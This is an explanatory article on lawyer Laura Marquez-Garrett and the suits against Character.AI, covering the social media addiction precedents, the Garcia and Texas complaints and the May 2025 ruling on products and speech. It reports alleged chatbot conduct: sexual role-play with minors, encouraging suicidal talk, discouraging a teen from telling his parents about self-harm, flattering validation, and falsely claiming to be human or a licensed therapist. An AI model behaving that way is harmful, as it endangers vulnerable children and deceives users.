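# Laura Marquez-Garrett and the product-liability suits against Character.AI

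## Who is Laura Marquez-Garrett, and how did suits against social media companies lead to suits over chatbots?

Laura Marquez-Garrett is an American lawyer who sues technology companies on behalf of children and their families. Marquez-Garrett, who uses they/them pronouns, works at the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a Seattle firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021. The firm first sued social media companies and began suing chatbot companies in 2024. That October, it and the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal nonprofit, filed Garcia v. Character Technologies for a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after heavy use of Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots playing characters. The suit asked a court to treat the app as a product, subject to the same liability law as cars and power tools, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of it go forward.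 *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026), a survey of product liability law, describes that order as applying to a chatbot the reasoning that another court had used for Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat.

Before representing plaintiffs against social media companies, Marquez-Garrett graduated from Harvard Law School in 2002 and spent about twenty years at large firms, in what their biography at the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC) calls a "predominantly defense-oriented practice". They specialized in electronic evidence, such as the emails, logs and databases that each side in a lawsuit has to hand over to the other. At Lane Powell, their last firm before SMVLC, they founded and led the group that did this work, according to a speaker's biography from MTMP, a conference for plaintiffs' lawyers. That experience is useful for showing what a company knew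 about its own product. They moved to SMVLC in early 2022, in January according to the firm and February according to MTMP.

Their undated biographies give different totals for the complaints they have filed since then. Seton Hall Law, whose biography mentions events of 2024, lists more than 600. Aspen Ideas, at whose 2024 festival they spoke, lists more than 1,000 and says they represent over 4,000 families through the firm. SMVLC lists more than 1,200, probably the latest count because its biography mentions an award from 2025. These totals don't measure how many suits succeeded. In mass litigation, a lawyer can often file a short form that adopts a long master complaint, which helps explain the high totals.

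### The legal terms

Most American suits over injuries allege negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this caused the harm. Under strict product liability, a maker is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, however careful it was. American courts adopted the rule widely in the 1960s, partly on the ground that a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers and an injured buyer can't. But the rule applies only to products. Someone who sells a service, such as a dentist or an accountant, is generally liable only for carelessness, so a plaintiff's case can depend on whether an app is a product or a service.

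A design defect is a danger that comes from the design itself, so every copy of the product has it, unlike a cracked bolt in a single car. Many courts look for one by weighing the design's risks against its benefits and asking whether the maker could have used a safer alternative. Failure to warn is a separate claim that the maker did not tell users, or their parents, about a danger it knew or should have known about. For example, a well-designed medicine can still need a warning label. Plaintiffs can also bring both claims as negligence, without relying on strict liability, which became important in Los Angeles.

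The main obstacle for anyone suing a social media company is Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can sue the author of the post but usually not Facebook. Companies tend to raise this defense in a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the judge denies the motion, the case goes on to discovery (the exchange of evidence) and then to summary judgment or trial, as the digital rights group EFF explains. The plaintiff hasn't proved anything yet, but discovery gives the plaintiff access to the company's internal research and emails. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a defendant with a winning legal argument may have to pay for a lot of discovery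 before the argument succeeds.

### Suing over features instead of posts

Plaintiffs could get around Section 230 by suing over a product's design rather than over what users posted. An important precedent came in 2021 from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. In Lemmon v. Snap, parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. They claimed that Snap had built a feature that encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously, and they did not sue over anything users had posted. The court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because Snap's duty to make a reasonably safe product was separate from its role in publishing messages.

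The addiction suits extended this argument from one filter to whole platforms. The plaintiffs attacked endless feeds, algorithmic ranking, push notifications, default settings that encouraged compulsive use, and the lack of age checks and parental controls. They argued that the company chose these features to keep young people on the app, that the features worked, and that some children began to use the app compulsively and became ill as a result. They also argued that the company could have built the app differently, or at least told parents what it knew. None of this depends on the content of a particular post. The obvious reply is that a feed holds people only because of what is in it, and that a claim against the way a company arranges posts is really a claim against publishing. Judges have found it hard to separate design from publishing, and they have drawn the line in different places.

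The approach is decades old. Bergman had represented people with asbestos diseases before he founded SMVLC. In asbestos cases from the 1970s on, courts held manufacturers liable for failing to warn workers of a danger that the manufacturers knew about or could have discovered. In the classic design case, over the Ford Pinto, a California jury heard in 1978 that Ford's own crash tests had shown the car's fuel tank to be vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and that the company had passed over inexpensive fixes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The tobacco litigation added claims about addiction and suits by states to recover public money spent on the sick. It led in 1998 to a settlement between the largest cigarette makers and 46 states.

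The suits against social media companies are often compared to those against tobacco companies. Bloomberg Government's *Social Networks Face Big Tobacco Moment Over Addiction Cases* (2026) made the comparison on the day the first social media trial opened. The comparison has limits, because cigarette makers could not invoke Section 230 and nobody now disputes that nicotine is addictive, whereas Meta argues that psychiatry does not recognize social media addiction as a diagnosis.

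### Is an app a product?

In 2023 courts disagreed about whether social media platforms were products. That March, in Jacobs v. Meta, a California trial court took the view that a platform connecting its users was more like a service than a product, so strict liability would not apply.

In the federal addiction cases in Northern California, the companies also asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for an all-or-nothing answer on whether software is a product. In November 2023 she declined, and instead considered whether each feature resembled something that product law already covers. Parental controls on an app, for example, clearly resemble the childproof cap on a medicine bottle. Under this approach, a plaintiff doesn't have to show that software in general is a product.

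The Verge Today (2023) reported the order as a defeat for the companies, and it mostly was, though the judge granted part of their motion. Claims about weak parental controls and age checks survived. Section 230 barred the design-defect claims about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, which she regarded as ways of publishing other people's content. These features had drawn the most complaints, and the plaintiffs' main remaining claim about them in federal court was that the companies had failed to warn users.

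The state court in Los Angeles ruled nearly the opposite way. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the cases there, had dismissed the strict product liability claims in October 2023 and kept the negligence claims, but she took a narrower view of Section 230. Two years later she ruled that teenagers had enough evidence for juries to hear claims about endless scroll, autoplay and push notifications (Dinzeo, 2025, *Social media platforms will face US jury*).

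### The first trial

More than 3,000 suits are proceeding together in the Los Angeles court, and a group of similar size is before Gonzalez Rogers, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). Because no court could try them all, the judges pick a few representative cases, known as bellwethers, and the results help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

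The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles bellwether was a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She alleged that she became addicted to social media as a minor and suffered anxiety, depression and body-image problems as a result, according to *Social Media Companies Face Landmark Child Safety Litigation* (2026). SMVLC brought the suit, and the Daily Journal reported that Mark Lanier of Houston would lead it in court. Snap settled on January 20, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) reported that TikTok reached a deal a week later, hours before jury selection started. Meta and YouTube were the remaining defendants when the trial opened on February 9.

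On March 25, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn young users of the dangers (Smith, *Legal expert calls verdict in social media addiction trial a promising development*, 2026). It awarded $6 million, half of it as compensation. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) puts the punitive damages at $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Google objected that the case "misunderstands YouTube", which it called a streaming platform, not a social media site. Kuhl's court refused in June to overturn the verdict, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

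The money is trivial to companies of this size, but the plaintiffs persuaded a jury to connect particular features to one person's illness, which many lawyers had thought the hardest part of the case. The verdict rests on negligence, however, so it leaves open whether a social media platform is a product.

### Settlements, and an unanswered question

As of early November 2026, K.G.M.'s case was still the only personal-injury case in the litigation to have reached a verdict. According to the Daily Journal, the second Los Angeles plaintiff, a Florida minor, settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment in July, days before jury selection. Two more teenagers were due to have their cases tried together that autumn. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that TikTok and YouTube settled with them first, followed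 by Meta at the end of October and Snap on November 2, after jury selection had begun. The settlement terms are confidential.

The federal suits have led to larger payments but no verdict. The school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky, brought the first test case, one of about 1,200 similar suits by schools (Fortune, 2026). The companies settled it in May for a total of $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. In August a trial of claims by 29 states against Meta began in Oakland. About a week later, Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion and to add safety features, including what *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) describes as a "hard cap" on daily use. States sue under different laws than injured individuals do, mainly consumer protection and privacy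 statutes. New Mexico, suing separately under its consumer protection law, had already won a $375 million verdict against Meta in March over the company's failure to protect children from predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks some of the companies' defenses are good, especially on causation, since it is difficult to show that a specific feature harmed a specific girl. But such a subtle point may not persuade a jury that dislikes the defendant, so the companies settle even cases they might win. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, observes that this defeats the purpose of bellwethers, or test cases, because the parties learn little from a settlement about how the next jury would decide.

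No appeals court has decided whether Section 230 covers these claims, either. Meta appealed before trial, arguing that the law protects it from being sued at all. On August 10, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals for lack of jurisdiction in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The court held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit, as Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reported, so Meta has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Thousands of cases could therefore go ahead with the Section 230 question unresolved, as The Next Web noted in the title of *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230*.

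### From feeds to chatbots

None of these trials or settlements had happened when SMVLC filed the Garcia suit in October 2024. The firm could draw on Lemmon and the feature-by-feature ruling of November 2023, and it had practiced its method on hundreds of complaints. On the podcast Scrolling 2 Death, Marquez-Garrett discussed three further suits the firm filed over Character.AI. SMVLC's *Laura Marquez-Garrett Featured in WIRED* (2026) credits Marquez-Garrett with a leading role in later cases against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

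The method needed some adjustment for chatbots. A social media company can say that someone else wrote a harmful post, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system, so a law about content supplied by others seems to offer much less protection. However, a chatbot's design is harder to separate from speech because the product consists almost entirely of words. Plaintiffs in the social media cases could point to a notification or a missing age check and say that it had nothing to do with speech. A lawyer who blames a conversation for a child's death has to explain which part of that conversation was design, and expect the company to argue that all of it is speech under the First Amendment.

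## What do the suits say is wrong with Character.AI?

Megan Garcia filed the first suit in federal court in Orlando on October 22, 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February at 14, ten months after he started using Character.AI. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the two had worked on earlier chatbots. The suit was the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*.

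### Ten months on the app

The *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (Bergman, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives Garcia's account of those months. Sewell began using the app on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked mostly to chatbots based on characters from Game of Thrones, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. By early summer he had become withdrawn and quit his school's junior varsity basketball team. He slept badly, and the school cited him six times for lateness. Late in the year he started paying the app's $9.99 monthly fee with the card he used for snacks. A therapist saw him five times in November and December, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. The therapist did not know about Character.AI, and Garcia says she and Sewell's father did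 not understand what it was.

Garcia alleged that several characters engaged in sexual role-play with Sewell, although he had mentioned his age in his chats. When he told the Daenerys character about suicidal thoughts, it kept returning to the subject and once answered his doubts with encouragement. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) quotes another exchange, in which he promised to keep living for the character's sake and it asked him to ignore other women's romantic interest.

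On February 23, 2024, after he had trouble at school, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about Dany. Five days later he found the phone and told the character he would come home to it, and it urged him to. He died by suicide moments later.

Garcia regards that last exchange as encouragement to die. The character's messages did not mention death, though, and a defense lawyer could have argued that the software was continuing a romance. Her case is stronger on the earlier messages, in which Sewell wrote about suicide more than once and, she alleged, the app neither offered help nor alerted his parents. The record of those chats is incomplete because users can rewrite a chatbot's replies, and some of Sewell's saved chats are labeled "edited". Garcia's lawyers acknowledged that they could not tell what the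 original replies had been, and said that the company should have them.

### The claims and the lawyers

The complaint has eleven counts. Two are for strict product liability, one for failure to warn and one for design defect. Two more repeat these claims under negligence, in case a judge ruled the app was not a product. Another is for negligence per se, which treats breaking a law as carelessness in itself, and is based on laws against the sexual solicitation of minors. Garcia also sued for deceptive trade practices, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and unjust enrichment from Sewell's fees and data. The remaining counts, for wrongful death, survivorship and the loss of her son's companionship, mostly determine who can recover money and for which losses.

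Besides damages, she asked for "algorithmic disgorgement", an order requiring the company to delete models it had trained on improperly obtained data. Her amended complaint of November 2024 also accused Google of aiding and abetting, and the judge ruled on that version.

Matthew Bergman signed the original complaint for SMVLC, and Meetali Jain signed for the Tech Justice Law Project. Marquez-Garrett did not sign it, but the signature block lists them and their colleague Glenn Draper among Garcia's attorneys. The complaint does not show who wrote which argument.

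### The features

Garcia's lawyers quoted many disturbing messages, but they based the product claims on app features that they said the company could have changed.

The lawyers first objected that anyone could open an account by typing in a date of birth. One of their testers entered a date exactly thirteen years earlier, and the app accepted it. The app also had a store rating of 12+ until August 2024. A truthful 14-year-old would have passed an age check set at 12 or 13, so this claim depends on the lawyers' proposed alternative, restricting the app to adults. They suggested a compulsory subscription as one way to do that. But Sewell paid for a subscription himself, so a fee alone would probably not have kept him out.

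The next group of features makes the software seem human. Three dots appear before a reply, as they do when a friend is typing, although the chatbot does not pause to consider its words. Characters stutter and write "Uhm" and "Heh". The company later gave them voices, and Garcia believes that Sewell used this feature. Her lawyers called these features anthropomorphic design and proposed removing the dots, the hesitations and the realistic voices, and stopping chatbots from calling themselves "I". Removing the dots would cost almost nothing, but a ban on "I" would be much harder to reconcile with an app for talking to fictional characters, and a court that weighed risks against benefits might well have rejected it.

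Some characters posed as mental health professionals, and Sewell used at least two of them. By August 2024, one "licensed" therapist character had taken part in more than 27 million chats. A trained, licensed therapist might have recognized that Sewell was in danger.

Finally, Garcia alleged that users could not exclude indecent content and that the app lacked an effective tool for reporting harm. In August 2024 a tester posing as a 13-year-old spent just under an hour on the app. A filter blocked replies eight times, but the sexual role-play continued. In one conversation the tester typed 80 words and the character produced 4,135, so it is hard to say that the user was leading. The lawyers argued that if the software could detect a violation, the company could also have made it stop. The test is good evidence of what a child could encounter that month, but weaker evidence of what Sewell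 encountered a year earlier, when the settings were different.

### Characters that claim to be human

The claim that characters insist they are real people illustrates the suits' overall theory. A tester using a 13-year-old's account asked a character called Mental Health Helper whether it was a real doctor. It replied, "I am a real person, I'm not a bot." Garcia's lawyers said the company programmed its characters to do this. A language model may do it without being programmed to, because it learns from human conversation, in which people say they are real when asked. That probably makes little difference to the claim, since the company could have trained the model to answer differently.

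The safer alternative is for a character to identify itself as an AI program when a user asks. Garcia traced the link to the harm through several steps. She alleged that Sewell, like many children his age, could not understand that Daenerys was not real. He believed she loved him and withdrew from other people. He wrote in his journal that when they were apart, both of them would "get really depressed and go crazy". Garcia argued that he eventually no longer wanted to live outside the app.

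Character.AI could point to an on-screen notice that everything the characters said was made up. The lawyers argued that the notice was in small type and that the characters contradicted it.

The lawyers cited a Google paper on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot, in which Shazeer, De Freitas and their co-authors warned that people treat humanlike software as a social partner even when they know it isn't human. The paper helps Garcia show that the founders knew of the danger, but it also suggests that an honest answer to "Are you real?" might not have ended Sewell's attachment. If so, the claim has to rest on all the human mannerisms together, and it becomes harder to name a safer design that would have saved him.

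### Whose words are they?

Garcia's lawyers argued that Section 230 did not apply, because the company's own model writes the characters' replies.

Users can create characters by supplying a name, a description, a greeting and sample dialogue, so the company might have argued that a character was its creator's content. The lawyers tested this argument in June 2024. They created a character with instructions never to kiss anyone, but she "kissed" the tester after a few exchanges. Another character told a story despite an instruction never to tell one. A third, Clean Talker, was supposed never to curse but supplied a list of curse words. Three short tests can't show how often the app ignores instructions, but they support the narrower point that the creator writes only the character's greeting in a chat and the model composes the rest of its lines.

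The alleged motive also differs from that of social media companies, which sell their users' attention to advertisers. Garcia's lawyers estimated that Character.AI cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 subscribers paying roughly $10 a month. They argued that the company profited mainly from the conversations, which it could use to train models that were valuable to Google.

However, attributing the words to the company invites a free-speech defense, and courts had already rejected suits over deaths blamed on video games and Dungeons & Dragons. In Garcia, the defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not a product. Her safest claims concerned the missing age check and reporting tool, since neither expresses an idea. The claims about mannerisms and false statements about being human were more exposed, because those features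 consist largely of words.

### The Texas families

Two Texas families, represented by the same two organizations, sued the same defendants on December 9, 2024. Marquez-Garrett again appears as counsel under Bergman's signature. The *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (Bergman, Jain and colleagues, 2024) identifies the children only as J.F., a 17-year-old boy with autism, and B.R., an 11-year-old girl.

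J.F.'s parents did not allow social media, limited his screen time, and set Apple's parental controls to block apps rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+, so he could download it without asking them, and he did in about April 2023, when he was 15. His parents say he lost twenty pounds in a few months, had panic attacks, and became violent when they restricted his devices. That November, his mother found the chats on his phone. According to the family, one character introduced him to self-harm and another discouraged him from telling his parents about it. The lawyers also included a screenshot of a message that they said presented killing his parents as a reasonable response to screen time limits.

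The lawyers reported that one character instead asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline. They blamed the inconsistency on a design that prioritized engaging replies over safe ones, and the rest of the characters' behavior on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever a user says. For example, when J.F. complained that his parents were somewhat overprotective, a character told him they were far worse than that. Garcia (2025) similarly told a Senate committee that chatbots constantly mirror and validate children's emotions.

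The allegations about B.R. are much less detailed. She downloaded the app at nine and used it for almost two years before her mother found out. Her mother says the app repeatedly exposed B.R. to sexual conversations and that B.R. developed sexualized behavior too early. Because B.R. was under 13, the suit added a claim under the federal children's privacy law, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data.

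The Texas case differed from Garcia in several ways. Both children were alive, and their families said the danger was continuing, so they asked the court to take the app offline until the defendants could show they had fixed it. The alleged harm included violence against other people. J.F.'s parents had also used the kind of controls that technology companies recommend, which made it hard to argue that more careful parents would have prevented the harm. But the lawyers acknowledged that J.F. had struggled at school before he used the app, and a defense lawyer would have asked how much of his later trouble had other causes.

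### The fight over arbitration

In March 2025 Google and the founders asked the court to send the Texas case to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute without a jury. They argued that Character.AI's terms of service bound the parents even though the parents had not signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). This is a serious threat to families who want a public trial, since arbitration usually takes place in private.

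The parents' lawyers had prepared for the defendants' request for arbitration. American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and in the complaint both parents canceled any agreement their children might have made with the company. They added that they had never agreed to the terms themselves. Companies often answer that the arbitrator, not a judge, should decide whether an arbitration clause applies. Here an arbitrator considered the question for one of the children and found that the claims fell outside the clause. A magistrate judge then let that child's claims resume, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). This happened in October, seven months after the defendants' request.

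### Three more suits

On September 16, 2025, SMVLC and the law firm McKool Smith filed two suits in Colorado and one in New York. Bergman spoke for SMVLC in its announcement, which summarizes the allegations from the plaintiffs' side (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025).

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, more than three months before Sewell died and almost a year before Garcia sued. Her parents allege that chatbots drew her into sexual conversations and isolated her from family and friends. They say she told the chatbots several times that she planned to take her life, and that the app did not offer help. SMVLC emphasizes that her journal and Sewell's both contained the words "I will shift", which it connects to a belief that they could enter the chatbots' reality. However, "shifting" to another reality was a TikTok trend before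 Character.AI launched, so the children could have found the idea elsewhere.

The New York plaintiff, a 15-year-old whom the firm calls Nina, survived a suicide attempt after her mother read about Sewell and blocked the app. Her family accuses Google of giving the app a fraudulent age rating in its Play Store. This claim would hold Google responsible for its own conduct, whatever its part in developing the technology. The second Colorado case concerns T.S., a 13-year-old who needed a smartphone for medical apps. Her parents blocked internet access and vetted every app she requested, but in August 2025 they discovered that she had been using Character.AI. Her case and J.F.'s raise the same problem with parental controls, one involving Apple's software and the other Google's.

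### The companies' replies

A Character.AI spokesperson said the company wanted the app to be "engaging and safe" and pointed to protections for children and suicide-prevention resources, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The company had announced these safety features on the day Garcia sued. Plaintiffs generally can't use a later fix to prove that an earlier design was defective, but they can use it to show that the fix was possible if the company denies that.

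The Texas lawyers argued that the changes did not work. The company had replaced its notice with a clearer one, which told users that they were talking to a chatbot and not a real person. When a tester asked a character about the new notice, the character still insisted that it was real.

After the Texas suit, Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google had stressed that it and Character.AI were separate companies, and that its spokesman José Castañeda had called user safety "a top concern". Shazeer and De Freitas did not respond to requests for comment.

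Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, Law360 reported, so no jury compared these replies with the families' evidence. The judge in Garcia had only assumed that the allegations were true, and no trial established whether Sewell believed that Daenerys was real, what the company knew about its child users, or whether the app caused his depression. Garcia relied heavily on timing, since Sewell's decline began soon after he started using the app. But a teenager who is already becoming depressed may retreat into an app. The company had the complete chat logs, which might have helped a jury decide between these explanations.

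## What did the court decide in May 2025 about products, speech and Google?

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida filed a 49-page order on the defendants' motions to dismiss. She dismissed one of Garcia's claims and allowed the rest to proceed against both Character Technologies and Google. As a judge must at this stage, she took Garcia's account of her son's ten months on the app as true.

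### A product, up to a point

Character Technologies argued that strict liability did not apply because it supplied a service rather than a product. The Florida Supreme Court follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that gives examples of products, such as cars, water heaters and chairs, but does not define the term. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. For example, a mother sued the maker of a video game after a player stabbed her son, but she lost because her complaint was about the game's ideas.

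Conway relied on cases that separate an app from the information it conveys. In 2022 a Florida trial court considered a claim that the Lyft app had distracted a driver who hit the plaintiff. The court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed. Conway similarly concluded that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

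The missing age check can clearly support a product claim under this rule, because an age check works the same way whatever the characters say. One that kept Sewell out would have prevented all his conversations, harmless or not. The characters' remarks about suicide can't support a product claim on their own, because any harm they did came from their meaning, as it might with a song or a novel. But Conway didn't exclude the remarks from the case. She reasoned that Sewell could have the harmful conversations only because of the alleged design defects, so the remarks could still help explain how a defect led to his death.

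Other complaints are harder to classify. Conway counted the characters' human mannerisms as design, although they include typed words such as "Uhm". Garcia could also have restated her complaint about the suicide remarks as a design complaint, by arguing that the company should have built the app to stop the role-play and offer help. Conway did not say whether that would count as design.

Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line "illusory" because nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. He considers design part of a developer's expression. He also argues that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check that the government could not constitutionally require. The Supreme Court weakened that last argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, though it did not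 rule on chatbots.

A month before Conway's order, a federal judge in Illinois took a view close to Goldman's in a suit over allegedly addictive video games. The plaintiffs said the companies could fix the games without changing any content. The judge compared such a fix to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers, in a passage that FIRE (2025), a free-speech organization, quoted in a brief to Conway.

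Garcia had argued in March that age checks, monthly fees and filters for obscene material are not speech and would not change how the company offered its alleged speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). This argument is more convincing for age checks than for filters, which work by removing words. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, thinks Conway got this part right. She writes in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that limiting the product claims to features avoided the free-speech defenses that media companies usually raise in such cases.

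### Did the court say that chatbots have no free-speech protection?

Conway accepted part of the company's argument and postponed deciding the rest. The titles of Legal Insurrection's *Judge Rules that AI Chatbots Are Not Covered by First Amendment* (2025) and Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) describe a ruling she did not make.

As Conway described it, the company argued that its users have a right to receive the characters' words. Garcia replied that the company couldn't invoke its users' rights. Courts usually let people assert only their own rights, but they make exceptions for sellers. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men the law barred from buying beer. Conway treated Character Technologies like that vendor and let it rely on its users' rights.

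The company still had to show that the characters' output is speech. It compared its characters to the computer-controlled ones in video games, which are protected by the First Amendment. Conway thought its lawyers had asserted the similarity without explaining it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot. Conway wanted to know why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) do the same. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage". The company therefore failed to end the case early, but it could make the argument again after discovery.

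Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority had treated a platform's selection of posts as expression. Barrett asked whether this would remain true as AI took over the selecting. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out their own decision. But Barrett wondered whether a human being makes an expressive choice at all when the owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model works out which posts those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the AI tool's decisions, presumably because a model, not a person, picks each word.

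This is thin support, because Barrett wrote only for herself and raised the question without answering it. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, makes a further objection in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). Barrett was discussing whether a platform makes an editorial choice when it removes other people's posts, whereas Garcia's case was about new text and its readers' rights. Calvert argues that it was odd to ask whether anyone had made an editorial choice once Conway had let the company rely on readers' rights. He thinks *Brown* settles the matter, since chatbots also communicate ideas through characters and dialogue.

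Garcia answered that people write a video game's plot and dialogue, whereas a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that produces human language without understanding it. She also argued that a listener's rights derive from those of a human speaker, and that no person in the case claimed the characters' words as their own. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief supporting her and urging Conway not to dismiss the case before the parties had gathered evidence.

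### Who is the speaker?

Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the First Amendment can protect speech even when no speaker is around to claim that protection. On a podcast that Volokh and Bambauer (2025) recorded two weeks before the ruling, he imagined a library robot that scans old books and puts them online. Someone heartbroken reads *Romeo and Juliet* there and dies by suicide. Shakespeare and the publisher are long dead, but Volokh is confident that the First Amendment would bar a suit against the company running the robot, because other people have a right to read the play. Garcia's argument about human speakers partly answers this example, since Shakespeare wrote the play but no person wrote the Daenerys character's messages.

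Volokh raises another example that is harder for her. He asks, as Bambauer reports, whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticizing Governor Ron DeSantis. If the output isn't speech, it's hard to see what in the First Amendment would prevent such a ban. Matthew Bergman responded to a similar worry in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). He called generative AI "purely a process of statistical correlation" and said that its output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. That supports the view that the output isn't speech, but it doesn't explain how courts would stop political censorship of chatbots.

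Volokh also rejects emotional manipulation as grounds for treating chatbots differently, because "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative". Bergman replied that it was "repugnant" to suggest that a minor has a constitutional right to sexual grooming by a "mechanistic predator". This reply is stronger because it depends on the user's age. Volokh conceded on the podcast that the rules might be different when a company can confidently tell that a user is a child.

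FIRE argued that people express themselves through a chatbot because developers select the training material and adjust the model until it gives the kind of reply they want, and users guide it with their messages. FIRE added that several people have sued AI companies for defamation over chatbots' false statements, and that a statement can't be defamatory unless it is speech. Garcia had countered such arguments by describing an unpredictable system whose makers can't examine many of the functions behind its output, "let alone control them".

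This was awkward for Garcia because she also blamed the company for programming the characters to behave as they did, a point FIRE made by quoting her complaint. But a manufacturer can be responsible for a danger it should have foreseen even if it didn't choose each sentence, and she framed her negligence claims this way. The question of who creates the output was also difficult for the company. Goldman observes that its emphasis on listeners let it avoid answering, which could help it deny being a publisher if someone sued it for defamation.

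Goldman finds it obvious that "words strung together" are speech, and thinks Conway should have asked who was speaking. Bambauer points out that Conway referred to "expressions within the app" when she ruled on the product claims. It's difficult to exclude the characters' words from product law on the grounds that they are expression while also doubting that they are expression.

Even if Conway had ruled that the output was speech, Garcia's suit could have continued. Garcia argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene material or speech that furthers harmful conduct, and that the court should in any case apply a less demanding test than the one used for most restrictions on speech. Courts have refused to hold musicians and broadcasters liable when a few members of a large audience hurt themselves, but a chatbot talks to one person at a time and may have a long record of what that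 person has told it. Bambauer thought some negligence claims over speech should succeed, but Volokh doubted that a developer could reliably tell a suicidal user from one who was role-playing.

### How Google came into the case

Garcia's case against Google begins with LaMDA, a chatbot model that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on at Google. According to her complaint, as Conway summarized it, they asked to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much into the text, because people assume that words they understand come from someone. Garcia alleged that Google nevertheless encouraged the two men to keep developing the technology, and that they began work on their startup before they left in November 2021.

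Character.AI went online about a year later. In May 2023, about a month after Sewell started using the app, the startup arranged to use Google's cloud services, including the specialized chips that ran its model. Google received a convertible note, a loan the lender can exchange for shares. In August 2024, five months after Sewell's death, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model, rehired both founders and hired several key employees. Because the license came after his death, it can be evidence of how close the companies were but could not have contributed to the harm.

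### Google as a maker of parts

In Florida, a company that supplies part of a finished product, known as a component-part manufacturer, can be liable if the part is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable for a part that isn't defective if the company substantially participates in building the part into the product, and the combination makes the product defective and causes the harm.

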